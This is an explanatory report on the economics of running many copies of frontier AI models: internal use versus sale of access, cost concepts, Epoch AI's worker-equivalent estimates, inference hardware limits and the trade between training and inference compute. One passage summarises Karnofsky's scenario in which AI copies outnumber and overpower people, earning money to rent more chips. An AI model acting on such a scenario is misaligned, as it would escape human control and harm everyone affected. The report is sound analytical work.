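# Cheap AI Copies and Who Controls Them: Internal Use or Sale of Access

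## What a copy of an AI model is, and what it means to keep it or sell it

A leading AI model is expensive to create, but each run costs comparatively little. Its owner can run many copies at once, all with the same abilities, and the supply of computer chips is the main limit on their number. The owner also decides who can use the copies, whether only the company itself, a few chosen partners, or anyone who pays. Some developers give up that control by publishing the model for anyone to download.

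Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to choose between using a new model internally and selling access to it in early 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's own account of the model and its tests, staff could use an early version from February 24, after a 24-hour review meant to guard against damage to internal systems. From the next morning, Anthropic could use its chips to run Mythos for its own engineers, run it for customers, keep running the older models that customers were already paying for, or train a new model, but chip time spent on one of these was unavailable for the others.

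Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos on general sale. It offered the model only to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It said the main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but noted that its own safety policy did not require the restriction. Cost may also have been a factor. A leaked draft announcement quoted by The Decoder described the model as "very expensive for us to serve". A week after the April 7 announcement, Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* pointed out that Anthropic was already short of chips for the models it sold.

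### Training, weights and inference

A model of this kind is a network of simple calculations joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights are stored as a very large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) put the cost of a training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable, at close to $1 billion.

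Inference is running the finished model. Chips load the weights, take in a user's text and produce a reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, and developers measure and price use by the token. Developers use computation, or "compute", once to train the model and again for every token during inference. A model that reasons at length before answering, or works for hours on a programming task, uses far more tokens than one that replies at once, so the cost of running the same weights depends on the job.

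A copy is one running instance of the model. To make another, an engineer loads the same weights onto another set of chips, without training the model again. The research group Epoch AI calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". It estimates roughly that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. The cluster that trained a model could therefore run hundreds or thousands of instances of it the next day. In Epoch AI's simple model, doubling the number of copies doubles output, leaving aside any fall in price that the extra output brings. One instance can usually process requests from many users at once, so a count of instances may understate the number of tasks under way.

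### Fixed, marginal and opportunity cost

In a hypothetical example, a developer has spent $400 million training a model and owns the chips to run it. Each copy occupies 32 chips, which together cost $16 an hour in electricity and upkeep. Customers would pay $100 for an hour of the copy's output.

The $400 million is a fixed cost because the developer has spent it whether it runs one copy or ten thousand. Spread over a thousand copies running nonstop for a year, it comes to about $46 per copy-hour, and over two thousand copies, about $23. The $16 is the marginal cost, the cost of each additional copy-hour.

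If the company's own researchers use the copy for that hour, the company still spends $16 on electricity and upkeep, and it also gives up the $84 it would have cleared from customers. That $84 is the opportunity cost, so the hour costs the company $100 in total. The company does better to keep the copy if the hour is worth $150 to its research, but to sell access if the hour is worth only $60. If chips are idle because customers have no more work to send, the opportunity cost falls to zero and any use worth more than $16 is worthwhile. The cost of training doesn't affect this comparison. It matters earlier, when the company decides whether to train the model, and later, when it has to earn the money back.

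GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, illustrates the gap between fixed and marginal cost. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $40 million for training the model, compared with a few cents for a single query. At three cents per query, $40 million would cover about 1.3 billion queries.

Analysts disagree about which cost now constrains the industry. Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued in January 2025 that reasoning models had brought marginal costs back to a business used to having almost none, because more use now means more expense. Stratechery responds that electricity costs little compared with the chips, so anyone who owns AI chips will keep them busy regardless, and the important decision is what to use them for. At Microsoft, for example, finance chief Amy Hood told investors that new GPUs went first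 to the company's Copilot products, then to research and development, and the rest to Azure, which rents computing to customers. She said Azure's growth figure would have been over 40 percent if it had received all the GPUs that came online in two recent quarters.

That reasoning fits a company that owns its chips. A company that rents them by the hour pays more with every copy it adds, so O'Laughlin's description is more accurate in that case. Stratechery expects Anthropic to face both problems, first running short of chips and then paying high prices for more.

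### Software, human experts and AI models

Ordinary software costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy, partly because it often runs on the buyer's own computer. A human expert cannot be copied, so a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to find or train another person, and the training takes as long as it did the first time. An AI model's skill can be copied as easily as software, but each copy ties up expensive hardware while it works, much as a surgeon can work in only one operating theatre at a time.

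Epoch AI observes that a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person, because all the copies share the benefit. An AI developer that refuses a customer loses the sale, but it can use the freed chips for its own projects the same day, so the refusal may even be profitable. That is rarely true for a software company, which saves almost nothing by refusing a customer.

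### Forms of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (which lets a customer's software send requests over the network), downloadable, and fully open. Four forms are enough to discuss who controls the copies.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who pays for the chips | Who can withdraw access |
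|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer, from its own staff |
| Selected partners | The developer | The partners through fees, or the developer as a subsidy | The developer, partner by partner |
| General sale | The developer | Customers, through fees | The developer, for one customer or for all |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once someone has downloaded them |

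"Holds" here means controls. The file may sit in a cloud company's data centre, on chips that the developer rents.

When a developer keeps a model for internal use only, it receives all of the copies' output. Google's engineers, for instance, have an internal-only coding assistant called "Gemini for Google", which Delaney and Acharya describe as trained on the company's proprietary data. Such use is usually called internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define this as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, but the term is more useful if it covers any use a developer makes of its own model for its own work, since a company does not stop using a model when it starts to sell it. Solaiman's "fully closed" level does not show how much a model is used, which can range from not at all to heavily. Anthropic, for example, described Mythos Preview in a risk report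 as in heavy use within the company for coding, data generation and other tasks. A developer can also limit its own use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next.

Whether a developer gives access to selected partners or sells it generally, outsiders get the model's output and never the weights. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer provides capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke their access. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group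 using its coding tool to break into roughly 30 organisations, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts. A ban stops further use but cannot take back what the customer has already received, including any outputs saved to train a model of its own (a technique known as distillation).

Within general sale, who pays for heavy use also depends on the pricing. A customer charged by the token covers the cost, but a subscriber on a flat monthly fee does not, and the developer has to find the chips to serve the subscriber's requests. Stratechery gave this as one reason a wide release of Mythos would have made Anthropic's shortage much worse.

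A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall open-weight models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls a model "fully open" when its source code, training data and everything else are public along with the weights. A model that is merely downloadable usually comes with its weights and design, while other parts stay private. Those parts matter to a researcher who wants to study how the model was made, but someone who only wants to run copies needs just the weights and design, and must supply the chips.

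A developer can use more than one form at a time. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Fortune (2026) called the release a considerable step for a company that had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release. Developers can also pull back from wider release, though releasing open weights is permanent. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30.

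### Secrecy and exclusivity

A model is secret when people outside the developer do not know that it exists, and exclusive when they cannot use it. The two often go together, but they did not for Mythos. The public learned of the model on March 26, 2026, a month after internal use began, because Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan reported that some early-access customers were already trying it by then, so the model had been unknown to the public without being exclusive to Anthropic. After April 7, anyone could read a long technical account of Mythos, but hardly anyone could run it, so it was nearly exclusive without being secret.

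OpenAI made a similar split in the summer of 2025. It had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and Delaney and Acharya noted that August that the company would not release it for months. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof for more than 150 years. The proof was made with a "research" version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Earlier periods of internal use drew less notice. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and they cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

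Secrecy and exclusivity give a developer different advantages, and it can lose one without losing the other. Secrecy keeps rivals from learning what is possible and how far behind they are. A leaked document or a law that requires disclosure can end it suddenly without enabling anyone outside the company to run the model. Exclusivity keeps rivals from using the model, and it lasts until the developer grants access, somebody steals the weights, or another company builds something as good. A theft could end exclusivity even if the public never learns that the model exists.

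According to more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills, by late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and people inside both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. How such a decision would affect everyone else depends on how many copies of a model there can be and whom they work for.

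## How many copies a developer can run

One copy can serve many users at once, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work gets done. Analysts instead convert computing capacity into worker equivalents, the number of people who would do the same work in a day. In October 2025, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated the company's capacity at about 7 million worker equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

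### From chips to workdays

Epoch AI first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. It estimated that 44 percent of this, or roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents, was running finished models and the rest was used for training and experiments.

Nvidia rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in inference. Chips that serve a model spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed they reached only 5 to 30 percent of that rate. On that basis, OpenAI's inference chips could do around 10²⁵ operations a day.

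Each token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every weight the model uses. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights, called the "active parameters", for any given token. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights but only 32 billion active ones. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, which means 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by that range gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

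Epoch AI also estimated the same number from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for software customers, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and took a median of 19 trillion. It also noted that Google had reported a similar volume, around 35 trillion a day. Google's figure supports the estimate less than it appears to, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) points out that a later Google total very likely included input tokens as well as output tokens.

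The last step converts tokens into human work, which Epoch AI did in two ways. The first assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's daily output of 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people. The second uses software tasks on which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has timed skilled people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million combines the two conversions.

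The task-based conversion is the better guide for programming because it counts all the tokens the model used to finish the job, including any long-winded reasoning. It is less useful for other work, such as Epoch AI's example of translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take.

The figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. Many other tasks were beyond GPT-5 no matter how much computation it used. Most of the tokens behind the figure were also already going to customers, so OpenAI did not have all of that capacity to spare. It could have moved its other chips to inference, which by the same arithmetic would give about 16 million workers, but that would have left no chips for training the next model.

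### Why the interval is so wide

The top of Epoch AI's interval is about 750 times the bottom because the uncertainties in its inputs multiply. The daily token count could be anywhere in a tenfold range, mainly because outsiders know neither GPT-5's size nor how efficiently OpenAI uses its chips. The number of tokens in a human workday ranges from 240,000 to 8 million, a 33-fold difference. Pairing the lowest token count with the most demanding workday gives 1.25 million workers, and the opposite pairing gives about 420 million.

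Better information would narrow the first of these ranges more than the second. OpenAI knows how many tokens it produces, but the number needed for a day's work would vary from job to job even if OpenAI published everything.

Earlier estimates divided the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain guess, then 10²⁵ operations a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's article describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million is only about 70 times larger. Part of the gap comes from working hours. The brain-based method counts 24 hours of computation a day for each worker, whereas the token-based method counts eight hours' work. Counting eight hours in both raises the brain-based figure to about 350,000, still 20 times below Epoch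 AI's median. The rest of the gap arises because GPT-5 needs far fewer operations to finish an hour's programming than the brain is guessed to perform in an hour.

### Reusing the compute that trained the model

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had given a much larger number in 2022. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, argued that whoever builds the first human-level AI system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He wanted to show that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, because the systems could come to outnumber people.

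Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that a copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel at the time, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He thought the number would then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could look for ways to run on fewer of them.

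Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power future AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, on the early side of the report's range. He also assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that the training run would be about ten times larger than the report expected anyone to be able to afford by then. He noted that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies.

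The argument depends mostly on the size of the training run, 10³⁰ operations. At Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁵ operations a day, OpenAI's inference chips would need about 270 years to perform that many. They would need ten days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a ten-thousandth of the size. By Karnofsky's figure for the computation a copy uses, the smaller run's operations would be enough to run one copy nonstop for about 32,000 years, or some 145,000 worker-years of eight-hour days.

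Estimating from tokens gives a somewhat higher answer. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and so needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Then 10²⁶ operations produce 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 2.4 million tokens per workday, towards the middle of the range from METR's tasks, that is 208 million workdays, or roughly 870,000 worker-years of 240 workdays each. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

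| Change to the illustration | Worker-years |
|---|---|
| No change | 870,000 |
| A workday takes 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | 8.7 million |
| A workday takes 800,000 tokens | 2.6 million |
| A workday takes 8 million tokens | 260,000 |
| A token takes 100 billion operations | 1.7 million |
| A token takes 600 billion operations | 290,000 |
| The chips run the model half as efficiently as they trained it | 430,000 |
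| Training took 10²⁷ operations, with a model of the same size | 8.7 million |

The last row overstates the number of copies for larger training runs, because developers usually spend extra training compute partly on a bigger model, which costs more to run. By a common rule of thumb, the number of parameters grows with the square root of the training compute. A run 10,000 times larger would then produce a model that needs 100 times as many operations per token, and the 870,000 worker-years would become 87 million. A token-based calculation can therefore come close to Karnofsky's several hundred million, but only if someone first carries out a training run on his scale.

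His argument also concerns the total amount of work, not the number of copies working on a given day, which depends on how fast the cluster is. A cluster that did the 10²⁶ operations of training in 100 days could afterwards supply about 3.2 million workers at a time if it ran the model as efficiently as it trained it. Clusters usually run models less efficiently than they train them, more because of memory than arithmetic.

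### Memory, batching and speed

To produce a token, a chip must first read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion weights, stored at four bits each, fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

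In the example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The rack first processes the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill, and saves the intermediate results in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic and takes about 1 millisecond per user. In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the rack has to read the weights again for each token. Over 1,000 tokens, these reads take 868 milliseconds, however many users there are. Reading the KV caches adds about half a millisecond per user.

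This makes it very wasteful to serve one user at a time. In Epoch AI's simplified model, a rack needs about 869 milliseconds to answer one person and 918 to answer a hundred, because it reads the weights once for all of them. Engineers call this batching. They also start the prefill for the next batch while the rack waits for memory. Batching stops increasing the rack's total output at around 870 users, when the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data. Beyond that point, each additional user slows down all the others.

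Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. It therefore lowered its estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Long inputs reduce the number of users much further, because each user's cache grows and the amount of arithmetic grows even faster. With 25,000 tokens of input, the useful batch shrinks from about 870 users to 130. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, around 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second in reply to 8,000-token inputs. For 128,000-token inputs, its estimate was 500 million tokens a second, a fortieth as many.

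Coding agents, programs in which a model works through a software job over many steps, are among the most hardware-intensive uses. In the recorded sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median request had 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. Most of that input is the history of the session. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that a server can keep the cache from one step to the next and process only what is new. The history therefore takes less computation than a new document of the same length would. Epoch AI's example leaves out this saving and treats every request as new. Even with the saving, a token written by a coding agent ties up more hardware than one written in a short chat, so a worker-equivalent estimate that counts only output tokens, and treats them all alike, will be too high for this kind of work.

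A developer can also run each copy faster, at a higher cost per token. The simplest way is to use smaller batches. In Epoch AI's example, going from 870 users to 100 gives each person their answer about 1.4 times as fast, but each token takes up six times as much of the rack's time. The other way is to spread the model over more chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. The chips then have to exchange partial results, and every exchange adds a short fixed delay. On one common type of H100 server, the delay is 30 microseconds even if the chips are sharing a single byte. These delays soon make extra speed very expensive. Without them, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a developer could quadruple a model's speed each time it doubled the cost per token.

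The same analysis offers two rough rules for models that use all their weights on every token. A model four times as large runs at half the speed, and doubling a model's speed takes eight times the memory bandwidth. A software technique called speculative decoding can also increase speed. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the large model's weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI found that this can double the speed of a large model at no extra cost.

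Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, measured the trade-off in June 2026. It replayed recorded coding sessions on different machines, all running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept adding sessions until output fell below a set speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. Nvidia's GB300 sustained 57.5 sessions per chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Tuning may explain some of the gap. Nvidia supplied the settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and cautioned that the H200 setup might have more room for improvement.

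At 57.5 sessions per chip, a rack of 72 chips runs more than 4,000 sessions. A model spread across that rack would count as one copy, so a training cluster that can hold only a thousand or so copies may still do the work of millions of people. Each session's output depends on its speed. An agent that writes 20 tokens a second without a pause produces 1.7 million tokens a day, about 70 percent of the 2.4-million-token workday in the illustration above. At 60 tokens a second, it would do the work of two people.

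### Growth in capacity since 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The pace may have slowed a little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Capacity to run agents has grown faster than these figures suggest. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li (November 2026), reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the year, while capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times. The second figure relies on an index that Li introduced the same month in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Memory and communication are what limit agents,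 so a chip with faster memory can run more of them even if it calculates no faster. The 4.6-fold increase also exceeds the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI had projected in May for a model of fixed size.

If OpenAI's estimated 7 million worker equivalents in October 2025 grew 4.6 times, it would have about 32 million a year later. That assumes OpenAI's capacity grew in line with the world's and that its models needed no more computation per task than GPT-5 did. The first assumption is probably cautious, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The second is doubtful, because developers can improve results by letting a model work longer on each task. Anthropic is expanding faster than OpenAI. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated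 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI was growing threefold a year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of one very capable model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, examined whether there would be enough hardware for this. They used projected shipments of fast memory, the scarcest part of an AI chip, to estimate how many chips could be made from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using the most capable models of autumn 2026. Working around the clock, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9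 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run.

Those totals cover the whole industry, and much of the hardware will go to other companies or to training. A developer with a tenth of it, all devoted to inference, would still have between 3 and 17 million frontier agents. Li and Bye also count an agent's hour as equal to a person's, regardless of how much work each gets done. On hardware alone, then, "millions" is a modest forecast, and the "geniuses" part of Amodei's phrase is harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on its general capability index.

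It is less clear whether developers will have chips to spare. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, and noted that Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. Li and Bye see a possible glut by the end of 2027. They calculate that if only a fifth of the new hardware served paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion even if it kept growing fivefold annually. In a glut, developers would give up little or no revenue by keeping copies for internal work.

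## A few expensive systems or many cheap copies

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can use them to train a better model, to let each copy of its current model work longer on every answer, or to run more copies. Up to a point, one use can substitute for another. A weaker model can often match a stronger one by using more computation on each task, but this leaves fewer chips for other tasks. The developer can therefore run more copies at a given level of skill if it reached that level through training, which happens once, than if each copy needs extra computation on every task.

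### Moving cost between training and inference

A developer that expects heavy use can build a smaller model and train it for longer on more text. Each copy then takes less compute to run, and the longer training happens only once. In a 2023 review for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated that this approach could cut inference compute about fivefold in exchange for about 16 times as much training compute. That trade saves compute overall only if the original model's lifetime inference would have used at least 19 times as much compute as its training. Smaller increases in training break even at lower levels of use.

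Repeated sampling shifts compute from training to inference. The developer runs the model many times on one problem and keeps an answer that passes a check. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one right answer. Because the right answer still has to be recognised, the technique works best where answers are easy to check, as with software that must pass automatic tests. For such tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a millionfold increase in inference compute could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. Where answers are hard to check, they put the limit at about 28 times more inference compute for a tenfold cut in training compute.

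Mathematical proofs in a computer-checkable language are the clearest example of work that is cheap to check, but even there costs can be uneven. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, describes eight runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on each of two problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. Seven runs produced an accepted proof on one problem, but only one did on the other. Stopping each set of runs at the first success would have cost an estimated $5,839, nearly half the cost of the whole effort across 672 problems.

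A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, so that each step builds on the earlier ones. The length of this reasoning varies widely. According to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved a visual puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. More reasoning usually helps on hard problems, but the gains typically level off as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

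### A production function for copies

Epoch AI describes this tradeoff with a simple formula. Let T be the computation spent training a model, I the computation spent running it, and f(T, I) the output, such as lines of code of a given quality. The formula follows from two assumptions.

One assumption is that output is proportional to inference compute, I. With the model held fixed, twice as many copies do twice as much work. Output is then f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference from a model with training T.

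The other is that training compute can be traded for inference compute at a constant rate, c. If a developer divides training compute T by any number x, it can keep output f the same by multiplying inference compute I by x^c. In symbols, f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

Because x can be any number, we can set it equal to T. The training term becomes 1, which leaves f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). This equals g(1) × I × T^c by the proportionality assumption. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

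When c = 1, doubling either inference or training compute alone doubles output. Doubling both quadruples it, because the developer has twice the inference compute and gets twice as much work out of each unit. In general, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The ranges in Villalobos and Atkinson's review imply about 0.6 for longer training of smaller models, 1.5 for repeated sampling with expensive checks and 2 for repeated sampling with cheap ones. Doubling both would therefore multiply output by three to eight, depending on the technique.

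The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between training and inference. With c = 1, a developer with 100 units gets the most output from an even split, because 50 × 50 is more than 90 × 10. For other values of c, training should get a share of c/(1 + c), or two-thirds when c = 2. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes the same point by holding performance constant and comparing the total computation needed. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could raise training to 10 and cut inference to 10, which would reduce the total from 101 units to 20 without users noticing a difference. In October 2025, an estimated 44 percent of OpenAI's chips were running finished models, which is close to an even split.

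Epoch AI sets out several limits. The trade between training and inference usually holds over only a few powers of ten, beyond which more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Increasing returns are still possible, because a developer that expands both together can stay within that range. They must eventually stop, though, because a model needs at least about one operation to produce an original token. The formula also assumes constant prices, but a developer that quadruples its output of code may have to sell it for less, so its revenue would grow less than fourfold.

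A limit that matters more for the choice between few systems and many is that the formula treats all work as interchangeable, so a thousand copies are always worth a thousand times as much as one. That is reasonable for fixing small software bugs. But if no copy can solve a problem at its usual level of effort, a thousand copies may produce a thousand wrong answers, and the developer has to spend more on each attempt to make it more skilled, instead of running more attempts.

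### Ord's case for fewer copies

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considers how many copies a training cluster can run as soon as training ends if that skill comes mainly from compute used at the point of use. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task to reach its best performance, the same chips can run one-hundredth as many copies. Developers could instead keep the original number of copies and run each one 100 times more slowly, but the total work done each day would be the same.

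In the previous section's illustration, the computation from one training run was enough for 870,000 worker-years. If each worker-year took a hundred times more computation, it would be enough for only 8,700, which could staff a large company but not a whole economy. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, likewise concluded that if the first human-level systems cost thousands of dollars per task, their owner could not suddenly deploy the several hundred million copies in Holden Karnofsky's scenario.

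Ord also expects the first systems of this kind to be expensive. If the skill came from training alone, a human-level system might, from the first day, cost far less to run than a person's wages. Its owner could spend the profits on more chips, run more copies and earn more. But each tenfold increase in inference per task could raise the running cost by up to tenfold, and at some point the system would cost more than the people it could replace. Governments might then be able to see human-level AI demonstrated, and researchers to study its safety, before it had much effect on the economy.

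How far this argument applies depends on how much of AI's progress comes from running models for longer. Ord reads the evidence as showing that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from text. Developers have since put a lot of computation into reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards successful answers, and Ord thinks it mainly helps models make good use of longer reasoning. But he acknowledges that reasoning models beat the models they were built from on maths and science tests even with their reasoning switched off. Some of what they learned in training evidently improves every token they produce.

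### The price of o3

The best-known case of very expensive inference is OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of the model on its visual puzzles, which are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 produced 6 samples per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one. The costs below are estimates based on the price OpenAI later charged for o3-pro.

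| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens used | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Both settings work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra money went to more attempts rather than longer ones. Per hundred puzzles, the expensive setting solved about 12 more for an additional $453,000, or roughly $38,000 each. For the same $456,000, the cheaper setting could have attempted about 17,000 puzzles of similar difficulty and solved nearly 13,000 of them. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, less than o3 cost at either setting.

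The result supports Ord on price, since a new level of performance first appeared at about 900 times the human rate. It is weaker evidence that this level could be reached only at that price. The cheaper setting already solved three-quarters of the puzzles, and ARC Prize emphasised that nobody could have got these scores by spending more on GPT-4. Most of the improvement came from the new training, and the thousand extra samples then raised the score further.

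### Scarce experts and plentiful assistants

A developer can use some of its chips to run many copies of a model at ordinary effort and the rest to run fewer copies at higher effort. Suppose it has enough chips for a million copies at ordinary effort, each about as useful as a capable assistant, and that the model matches a leading expert when it uses 100 times as much computation. The developer could run 10,000 experts on all of its chips, or 1,000 experts on a tenth of them and 900,000 assistants on the rest.

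In this situation, a count of "human equivalents" leaves out most of what matters. The thousand experts might design experiments while the assistants write the code and check the results, and the group's output would depend on how well the work divides. The developer wastes chips if the experts spend most of their time on jobs the assistants could do, and adding another 100,000 assistants achieves nothing if the existing ones are waiting for a decision that only an expert can make.

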